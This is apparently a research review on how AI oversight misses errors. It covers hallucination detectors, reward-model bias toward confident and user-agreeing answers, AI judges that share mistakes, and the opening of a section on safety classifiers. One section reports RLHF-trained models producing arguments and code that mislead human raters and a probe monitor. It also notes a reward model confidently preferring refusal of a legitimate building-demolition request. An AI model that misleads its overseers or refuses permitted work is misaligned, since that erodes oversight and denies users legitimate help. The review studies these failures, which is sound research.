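"Confident" means different things in the audit and in the studies of repeated errors. Apple's model stated a confidence near 100 for almost every answer, including answers that changed from one sample to the next. Repeated sampling ignores this stated confidence. Simhi and colleagues instead measured how strongly the model favored one answer over the alternatives. Repeated sampling depends on that same preference, so it works on errors that change between samples, like those of Apple's model, but fails when the model strongly favors a wrong answer.

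Much of the difference seems to depend on what the model has learned about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is drawing on a real connection between him and the city, the same one that lets it correctly produce the fact that he studied there. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace without any learned connection between her and that city.

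To sort the errors, the researchers blocked information about the subject's name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If blocking it changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as "associated" with the subject. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, five detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On associated errors, the same detectors reached only 0.48 to 0.69. Methods that compare repeated samples also struggled with associated errors. The researchers conclude that a model's internal states mostly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

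Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested directly whether misleading associations make a model's errors hard to detect. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on the biographies of some of them. In the training data, a person's surname determined facts such as birthplace with a probability the researchers set. They then asked the models about people who weren't in the training data. Some error detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when the probability was 0.9. Because the researchers changed only the strength of the association, the experiment is good evidence that the association itself can cause detectors to fail.

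They found a similar pattern in larger models by measuring how often a question's subject and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the two appeared together more often, GPT-5 and other models stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more often, even when they were wrong. On two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance where subject and answer appeared together most often. Retraining may not easily remove the problem. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a learner that generalizes well must rely on such correlations. The only alternative they describe memorizes its examples and can predict almost nothing about new ones.

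The Apple audit's questions about nonexistent things fit this account. A model with no learned association will probably invent a different answer each time. This is an inference, because the audit didn't classify errors by cause. Errors that come from learned associations don't always repeat either, since a model may have several competing associations.

### Larger models and easier questions

Whether errors repeat also changes as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, split models' errors into two parts:

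error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same over many attempts at a task, such as choosing the same wrong option every time, while variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question and calculated incoherence, their term for the share of the error that came from variance.

The study tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. The questions were grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them, with short reasoning treated as a sign of an easy question. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose as model size increased, though that trend was noisy. Across the frontier models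 and tasks in the study, longer reasoning went with more variable errors.

Hägele and colleagues report that combining several samples reduces the variable part of the error. They did not test hallucination detectors, but a method that looks for disagreement between samples should likewise work better on errors that vary. If so, repeated sampling would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions as models grow. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors on their science questions became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly.

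Suppose a small model makes 20 varying errors and 5 repeated ones per 100 answers, and a larger model makes 5 of each. A detector that catches 90% of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones would miss 7 of the small model's 25 errors and 5.5 of the larger model's 10. The detector's miss rate would rise from 28% to 55%, even though fewer errors would get through.

### Familiar topics

Cheang and colleagues also sorted the subjects of their questions into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, as a measure of how often each subject appears in training data. The table gives the Llama model's results for the least and most popular groups.

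| Subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The error rate fell from 95% on the least popular subjects to 48% on the most popular, which is strong evidence against claim (a) for topics that are well covered in a model's training data. But associated errors, which were hard for detectors to catch, rose from about 1% of errors to 29%, and from 1% of all answers to 14%.

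Darshan and colleagues measured miss rates of 42% for repeated errors and 8% for varying errors on trivia questions. If a monitor missed associated and unassociated errors at those respective rates, it would miss about 8% of errors on the least popular subjects and 18% on the most popular ones. This is only an illustration, because the two classifications are not the same. Per 100 answers, the monitor would miss slightly more errors on the most popular subjects (8.6) than on the least popular (7.9), even though the most popular subjects would have half as many errors.

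That would support claim (b) for detectors that rely on a model's internal states or uncertainty. But the evidence comes mainly from one set of fill-in-the-blank questions and two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered without web search. Page views are only a rough guide to what people ask an AI system about, and they don't show whether people check the answers.

In Scientist QA, all eight model configurations made fewer errors when at least one of the candidate scientists was in the top 1% for fame. GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting, for example, had an error rate of 5.1% in those cases and 10.9% otherwise. The models also erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, so a simple preference for famous names can't explain the mistakes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a strong link between a particular person and a particular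 fact, such as a prize or an institution.

Wang and colleagues show that detectors fail where associations are strong, which may or may not be where the topic is familiar. Two obscure names that appear almost only together would score high on the overlap measure they used, while a celebrity who appears in thousands of articles might overlap little with any one place.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that an entity's popularity does not improve every model's accuracy equally. The paper compared the accuracy of models' statements about 600 entities in three popularity tiers. It measured popularity by the number of facts recorded about each entity in the database Wikidata. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct in every tier.

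Detectors' accuracy also varies by subject, with no obvious connection to familiarity. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several statistics computed from a model's internal states. For the most severe errors, the best AUROC was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. The statistics that worked best in mathematics did not work best in the other two subjects, so a developer who chose a detector based on mathematical errors could end up with a poor one for counting.

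Hu and colleagues also tested models on familiar topics, using 500 questions about everyday decisions that most people could answer easily. One example they discuss is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for the Gemini model to 36% for the DeepSeek model, but the researchers designed the questions as traps, so these rates do not represent ordinary use. Someone who wants to wash their car would probably notice that walking is the wrong answer, but their familiarity with car washes would not help them spot a wrong opening date for a hunting season.

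## Reward models and the answers they overrate

A hallucination detector that misses an error leaves the answer unchanged, but a reward model's scores are used to train the model it monitors, so the errors it overrates can become more common.

### From pairs of answers to a trained model

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each, and people or another AI model mark the better one. The developers then take a language model, replace the part that picks the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give the preferred answer the higher score. If the preferred answer scores R₁ and the rejected one R₂, training minimizes

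loss = −log σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points means that the reward model gives the first answer an 88% chance of being the preferred one. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If the people who compared the answers tended to pick the one that sounded surer, the reward model will learn to give points for sounding sure.

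The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result for where this training leads if it runs to its optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

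Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 20%. If a passive monitor misses that error every time, users see it 20% of the time. But if a reward model scores the wrong answer 2 points above the right one, and β is 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e², or about 7.4, so the model gives it about 65% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. It also makes right answers more common wherever the reward model ranks them higher, which is why RLHF can improve a model overall.

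### Points for sounding sure

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor confidence for its own sake. The researchers took pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a common test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). A prompt explained the scale. The two main models tested were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

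Without the added confidence scores, both models usually picked the better answer. When the good answer had a low score and the bad answer a high one, they picked the bad answer substantially more often. The researchers also compared each answer with a copy of itself, changing only the score. Both models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. This preference is reasonable for good answers, but it also rewards confident errors. Other reward models had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias was weaker when the researchers left out the prompt explaining the scale, so the setup accounts for part of the effect.

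They then examined how this affects a trained model. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that need common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
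|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 72% | 21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76% | 17 | 0.58 |
| RLHF, some prompts ask for confidence | 77% | 22 | 0.51 |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 77% | 12 | 0.56 |
| Same prompts, corrected scores | 77% | 5 | 0.58 |

Ordinary RLHF reduced this model's calibration error on four of the six question sets, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it makes calibration worse. The second and third rows are a better test. Training used the same reward model in both, but in the third row some of the prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward high scores. Calibration error was higher in the third row on five of the six question sets, and the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, which means the model's stated confidence had become nearly useless for finding its mistakes.

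The researchers proposed two corrections. One trains the reward model further on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on the better answer in a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during training:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The reward model scores the answer without its confidence statement. The model then gets more reward for expressing confidence in answers that score above average and doubt in answers that score below average. Both corrections reduced calibration error in the table, but neither raised the AUROC above that of ordinary RLHF, so they would do little to help a reader find the wrong answers. Both also use the reward model's scores or the preference labels as a proxy for correctness. If the reward model overrates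 a wrong answer, the second correction gives the model extra reward for stating it confidently.

### The same bias in newer reward models

Two years later, reward models still penalized doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When only the right answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The reported figures imply that the leading model chose the wrong answer in about 27% of pairs when neither answer was hedged, and in about 54% when only the right one was.

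The leading model also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged version of the same answer at least 90% of the time on every question set. Training on such scores would encourage a model to state its mistakes without hedging, which might remove the reader's only cue to check them. On one question set, however, another reward model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

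This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared each reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which they differed on average, and removed the component along that direction before computing the score. Hedging a right answer then changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar fix for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it made the preferred label a better guide to correctness in three reward models and a worse one in two, including the leading model.

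The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to correct. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction from the activations didn't solve the problem, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. This bias matters for oversight because people have little reason to check an answer that confirms what they already believe. It can also affect widely used products. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered its users.

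However, a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident model. Lamparth and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same leading reward model to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After ordinary RLHF, the Llama model's stated confidence and accuracy had barely changed. One possible reason is that everyday answers rarely state a confidence level, so the reward model has little to overrate. That would fit the difference between the second and third rows of the table above.

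To fix a different bias, the researchers subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated in the reward model's scores, so penalizing one can push training towards another.

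They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a fix removed a bias, shifted the pressure to another bias or overcorrected. This holds even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because training moves the model towards answers that the set may barely contain. A reward model's miss rate on a standard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often it will miss errors in the answers it encourages. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out a shift to another bias or an overcorrection. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model and then measuring how length, confidence and agreement with the user have changed.

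### Training that misleads raters

Reward models learn from people, so an answer that exploits a reward model's weaknesses might also mislead a person checking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, using models with about 7 billion parameters. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

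The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. The task-specific one was trained on judgments that people had made of such arguments without a time limit. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This crude reward correlated with the raters' judgments more strongly (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as the raters' judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

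The raters, who had all passed a screening round, were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

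RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how the raters' mistakes changed. Its last column gives the raters' miss rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. For a fair comparison, it includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

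| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | Raters' miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. Less effort can't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and afterwards they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. They also gave more of the wrong reading answers a confidence of 100%. Outside an experiment, people would be most likely to act on those answers.

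RLHF changed the outputs in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or made up plainly irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to follow and contained fewer of the obvious slips that raters looked for first. One such program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. An automatic monitor also failed on these programs. It was a probe that had detected flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but here it performed close to chance.

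To test whether the flawed rewards caused the harm, the researchers trained models with an accurate reward, given only for choosing the right answer or passing every test in the benchmark. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved and the raters' miss rate rose much less. The explanations for the reading answers stayed unconvincing because the reward didn't cover them, and raters often said they were unsure. On programming, the raters became more confident and better calibrated. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused most of the harm, but the remedy is limited because an accurate reward requires someone to know the right answers. People tend to use reward models where nobody has a complete list of those answers.

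Later work gives this account mixed support. Fein and colleagues confirm that current reward models overrate answers because of how they sound. But Lamparth and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF left one model's confidence and accuracy unchanged, so RLHF does not always cause this damage. Neither team asked people to judge the trained model's answers, so neither tested the main finding about raters. Wen and colleagues' experiment covers only two tasks, with small models and strict time limits. A programming reward based on more than two tests might also have been harder to exploit.

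Their results also bear only indirectly on claim (b), that monitors miss more errors where trust is high. The experiment compares a model before and after training, not trusted situations with distrusted ones. It does support the idea of shared cues, because training against one monitor produced errors that a second monitor, the human rater, also missed more often.

### When a reward model is sure of its verdict

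If reward models made more mistakes when they were sure, their confidence would be a poor guide to where people should check. The evidence points the other way. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a reward model from a language model with 14 billion parameters. It reads two answers and picks A or B with a single token. Its confidence is the size of the gap between the two options:

confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

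If the confidence is 5 or more, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the model writes a comparison of the two answers before giving a final verdict. Zhu and colleagues tested this system on three benchmarks and checked what would have happened if the confident verdicts had been reconsidered.

| Benchmark | Share of verdicts that were confident | Errors when confident | Errors when not confident | Confident errors fixed by a second look |
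|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 59% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 34% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 8 of 48 |

The reward model's confident verdicts were more accurate on every benchmark, and accuracy also rose with confidence in six other language models. This is strong evidence against the idea that reward models are least reliable when they are most certain. But it concerns the reward model's confidence in its own verdict, whereas Leng and colleagues varied how confident the *answer* sounded. A reward model could be right in most of its confident verdicts and still be too easily swayed by a confident-sounding answer.

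The confident verdicts were also less reliable than the model's probabilities implied. A gap of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, or a chance of error below 1%, but the actual error rates were 3% on the easiest benchmark and 23% on the hardest.

Like other filters that use confidence, this one still misses many errors. On RM-Bench, confident verdicts made up 59% of the total and contained about 32% of the errors. The second look corrected many of the errors in the other verdicts but left the confident ones unchanged. Based on the reported accuracy, about half of the remaining errors were in confident verdicts.

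Reviewing the confident verdicts too would help, but it would leave most of the errors in place. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, about five in six confident errors remained after a second look, and on RM-Bench more than half did. In one example, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property, and the reward model confidently preferred a refusal to a practical guide covering permits and hazardous materials. Its second review repeated that nobody should answer such a request. The other recurring confident failures were subtle preferences about style or completeness, and mistakes in judging long chains of reasoning. By contrast, the model had low confidence in its choice between two explanations of a crystal defect, and its second review found that the one it had picked got the basic definition wrong.

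Confident mistakes are also the most damaging ones in training. Under the loss function for reward models, the difference between two scores is the log of the odds that one answer is better, which is the same quantity Zhu and colleagues use for confidence. The model in the earlier example gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, with β at 1. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 0.5 points above the correct one, training to the optimum raises its frequency to 29%; if the gap is 5 points, the frequency rises to 97%. Confident judgments that are correct have an equally strong effect in the other direction and are more common, so the trained model may well improve on average. But on the questions where the reward model was confidently wrong, the trained model would give the same wrong answer almost every time, and a detector that looks for disagreement between samples would rarely flag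 it.

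## AI checkers that make the same mistakes as the model they check

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling it again won't expose the error, but a different model might disagree. Developers therefore often have one model check another, or have several models vote, and treat agreement as a sign that an answer is correct.

Checking one model's answers against another's would work well if the models failed independently. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and they chose among the wrong options at random, only 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead each model failed on half of the questions the other got wrong, and they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time when both failed, 3.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, about eight times as many. When two models accept the same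 false claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call false agreement, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

### Similarity beyond accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of whether two models fail alike. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy will do so on only 50%. Error consistency, the measure that vision researchers introduced for image classifiers, corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted it to language models. Their version, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its top choice:

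CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that are as accurate as the real pair and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains.

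The researchers calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held in all 14 subjects of one question set and in most tasks of the other. It was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers train them on similar data.

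Stronger models might make similar mistakes because they fail only on the hardest questions. To test this, Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same in every group, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. The test is preliminary, because it averages over models of all abilities and doesn't show whether the trend persists among questions of equal difficulty.

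Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). These results are correlational, so something other than similarity could have caused the lenient marking.

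### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the results | Models | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard (four options) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard (mostly ten options) | 349 | 42% | 13% |

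Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But some pairs of models agreed far more often than that could explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Two models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. Agreement also rose with accuracy. The HELM regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average accuracy would agree on their errors about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy, and on Hugging Face the difference would be 5 points.

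Mistakes in the answer key could inflate these figures, because accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. Such mistakes were not the main cause of shared errors in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates instead of multiple-choice questions. Different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of outliers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as doubtful, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

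Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect checking by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge misses an error exactly when it would have made the same one. If the judge gets half of the questions the other model fails wrong too, and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, it will miss 30% of the other model's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance on four-option questions, it would miss 17%. In the experiment, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

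### False agreement between two checkers

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, two kinds of reading comprehension, and the sentiment of film reviews.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two checkers' miss rates, here the shares of false claims they accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

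false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would miss a false claim if their errors were independent, and the second is the covariance between their errors. Suppose the miss rates are 20% and 10%. With independent errors, both checkers would accept 2% of false claims. A correlation of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3%, for a total of 5%. The better checker misses 10 of every 100 false claims, and with this correlation the other catches five of those 10 instead of eight.

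More capable checkers can share a larger proportion of their errors and still let fewer false claims through. If two checkers each missed 20% of false claims and their misses had a correlation of 0.2, 7.2% of false claims would get past both. If the miss rates fell to 10% and the correlation rose to 0.4, 4.6% would get past both. But each checker would then catch 54% of the other's misses, down from 64%.

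The researchers obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability of "Yes", and they also used a probe trained on labelled claims. The first method accepted claims too readily, so they raised its threshold until it accepted as many claims as the probes did.

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
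| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs, and disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. A second type of probe also lowered false agreement, from 14.5% to 8.8%, without making errors more independent.

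The comparison favors the probes because they learned from labelled examples, while the text outputs were single-word answers with no reasoning. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on the misconception questions but barely changed on simple facts.

### A lower bound from contradictions

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge, using pairs of claims where exactly one is true. For example, one claim might say that 61 is less than 72 and the other that 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

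In the researchers' example, two checkers judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both checkers accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the actual rate of shared errors is 10%. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim. Only these six prove a shared error from the verdicts alone, which gives a lower bound of 6%. In the other four, at least one checker rejects the true claim, so the verdicts don't prove that both made the same mistake.

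The lower bound is weakest for the most consistent checkers. A checker that never contradicts itself accepts one claim in each pair and rejects the other. When it is wrong, it has the pair backwards, and no one can tell its verdicts from correct ones without knowing the facts. The lower bound would be zero even if two such checkers got every pair backwards.

This weakness appeared in the experiments. Training a probe on both claims of each pair pushes it towards consistent answers, and with these probes the bound accounted for only 5% and 21% of false agreement on the two reading tests. With probes trained on one claim from each pair, it accounted for 20% and 46%. On film reviews, the type of training made little difference. For text outputs at their original threshold, the bound accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement across four datasets, but much of that reflected a bias towards answering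 yes. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the bound accounted for 30% to 78%.

They also prove that no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can raise the bound without some assumption about which claims are true. The errors the bound leaves out may be the ones people are least likely to notice, since a contradiction can alert a reader as well as a program. The study had no human participants, so it didn't test this.

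### Mixing model families

People often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping its errors will be independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, this reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

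The formula shows why the benefit was small. For checkers with miss rates of 20% and 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 6.3% to 5.1%. Halving the weaker checker's miss rate instead, from 20% to 10%, lowers false agreement to 4.2% with the correlation still at 0.36. A more independent checker therefore doesn't help if it is also much less accurate.

The result was also disappointing partly because two of the five families each contained a single, relatively inaccurate model, which could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those families, mixing lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and left it at 8.4% with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring the errors that two particular models share is much more useful than knowing who made the models.

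Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. If k judges have an average error correlation r, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families. By the same measure, ten people were worth four to six votes.

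Many of the test items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity can't fully explain them, because on a different test with fixed correct answers, the panel gave only as much information as two independent votes.

The case for using diverse models is stronger when one model's disagreement is enough to prompt a check. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. Each question had four options, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A person would also still have to work out which model was right. On open-ended mathematics, where guessing rarely works, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems.

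Training can also benefit when two models make different mistakes. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The relationship held after controlling for the gap in accuracy, but it was much weaker.

### Whether shared errors fall where trust is high

These studies show that models share errors, but none recorded whether anyone relied on the answers. They offer only indirect evidence on claim (b), that monitors miss more errors where trust is high, through stand-ins for trust such as difficulty, topic and confidence.

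If people rely on AI more for easy questions, the results by difficulty are slight evidence against the claim. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models was flat across difficulty levels, except for a small rise on the hardest questions. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.7 independent votes, slightly more than their overall 2.2, but their errors were still far from independent.

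Common misconceptions are a more worrying case, because a reader who holds the same false belief has no reason to question the models. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that shared errors probably concentrate on such claims and on misleading wording. In their tests, the models were wrong on 39% of claims in the misconception dataset and 12% in the dataset of simple facts, counting only the half of claims on which each model's text output was most confident. But false agreement between text outputs was almost as high on one of the reading tests (20.7%) as on the misconceptions (21.0%), and nobody measured how familiar people were with either.

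*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on confidence. It analyzes 50 samples per question from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science. In 77% of cases, at least four in five samples gave the same answer. That answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below the 52% error rate across all cases. Consistency was a somewhat better guide to correctness for the smaller models in the study and in a separate mathematics test.

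Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, about twice as many as expected by chance given how often each model chose each option. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 could have been chance. GPT-4.1 repeated these shared wrong answers in about 85% of its samples, and the Claude models in about 78%, so neither repeated sampling nor a second model would have reliably exposed the errors.

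Repeating a shared error doesn't show unusual confidence in it, because GPT-4.1 repeated its most common answer 89% of the time across all the science questions. The comparison was also small, and some of the official answers may be wrong, since all four models rejected the official answer to six of the 46 questions.

Two larger studies suggest instead that shared errors are more common where checkers are less confident or disagree. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the less confident probe's confidence. False claims tended to have lower confidence, with average AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77 for the two types of probe. Kohli's reported figures imply that, in the main test, the judges were split on about nine tenths of the panel's wrong verdicts.

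Reviewing low-confidence claims would catch only some of the shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, about 23% of the least confident tenth of agreed claims were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims, so reviewing that tenth would leave roughly three quarters of the false agreements in place. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, a rate that someone who saw nine models agree would have little reason to expect. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

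## Safety classifiers and the cases they let through

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, judge whether a text is harmful. They check a user's request, a chatbot's reply or both, and the system then blocks the text, adds a warning or lets it through. A missed harmful text is usually a silent error, because the user sees an ordinary reply and can't tell that a check has failed. Other safety monitors check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes the risk that these monitors will lose coverage if models reason less visibly.

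### From a score to a decision

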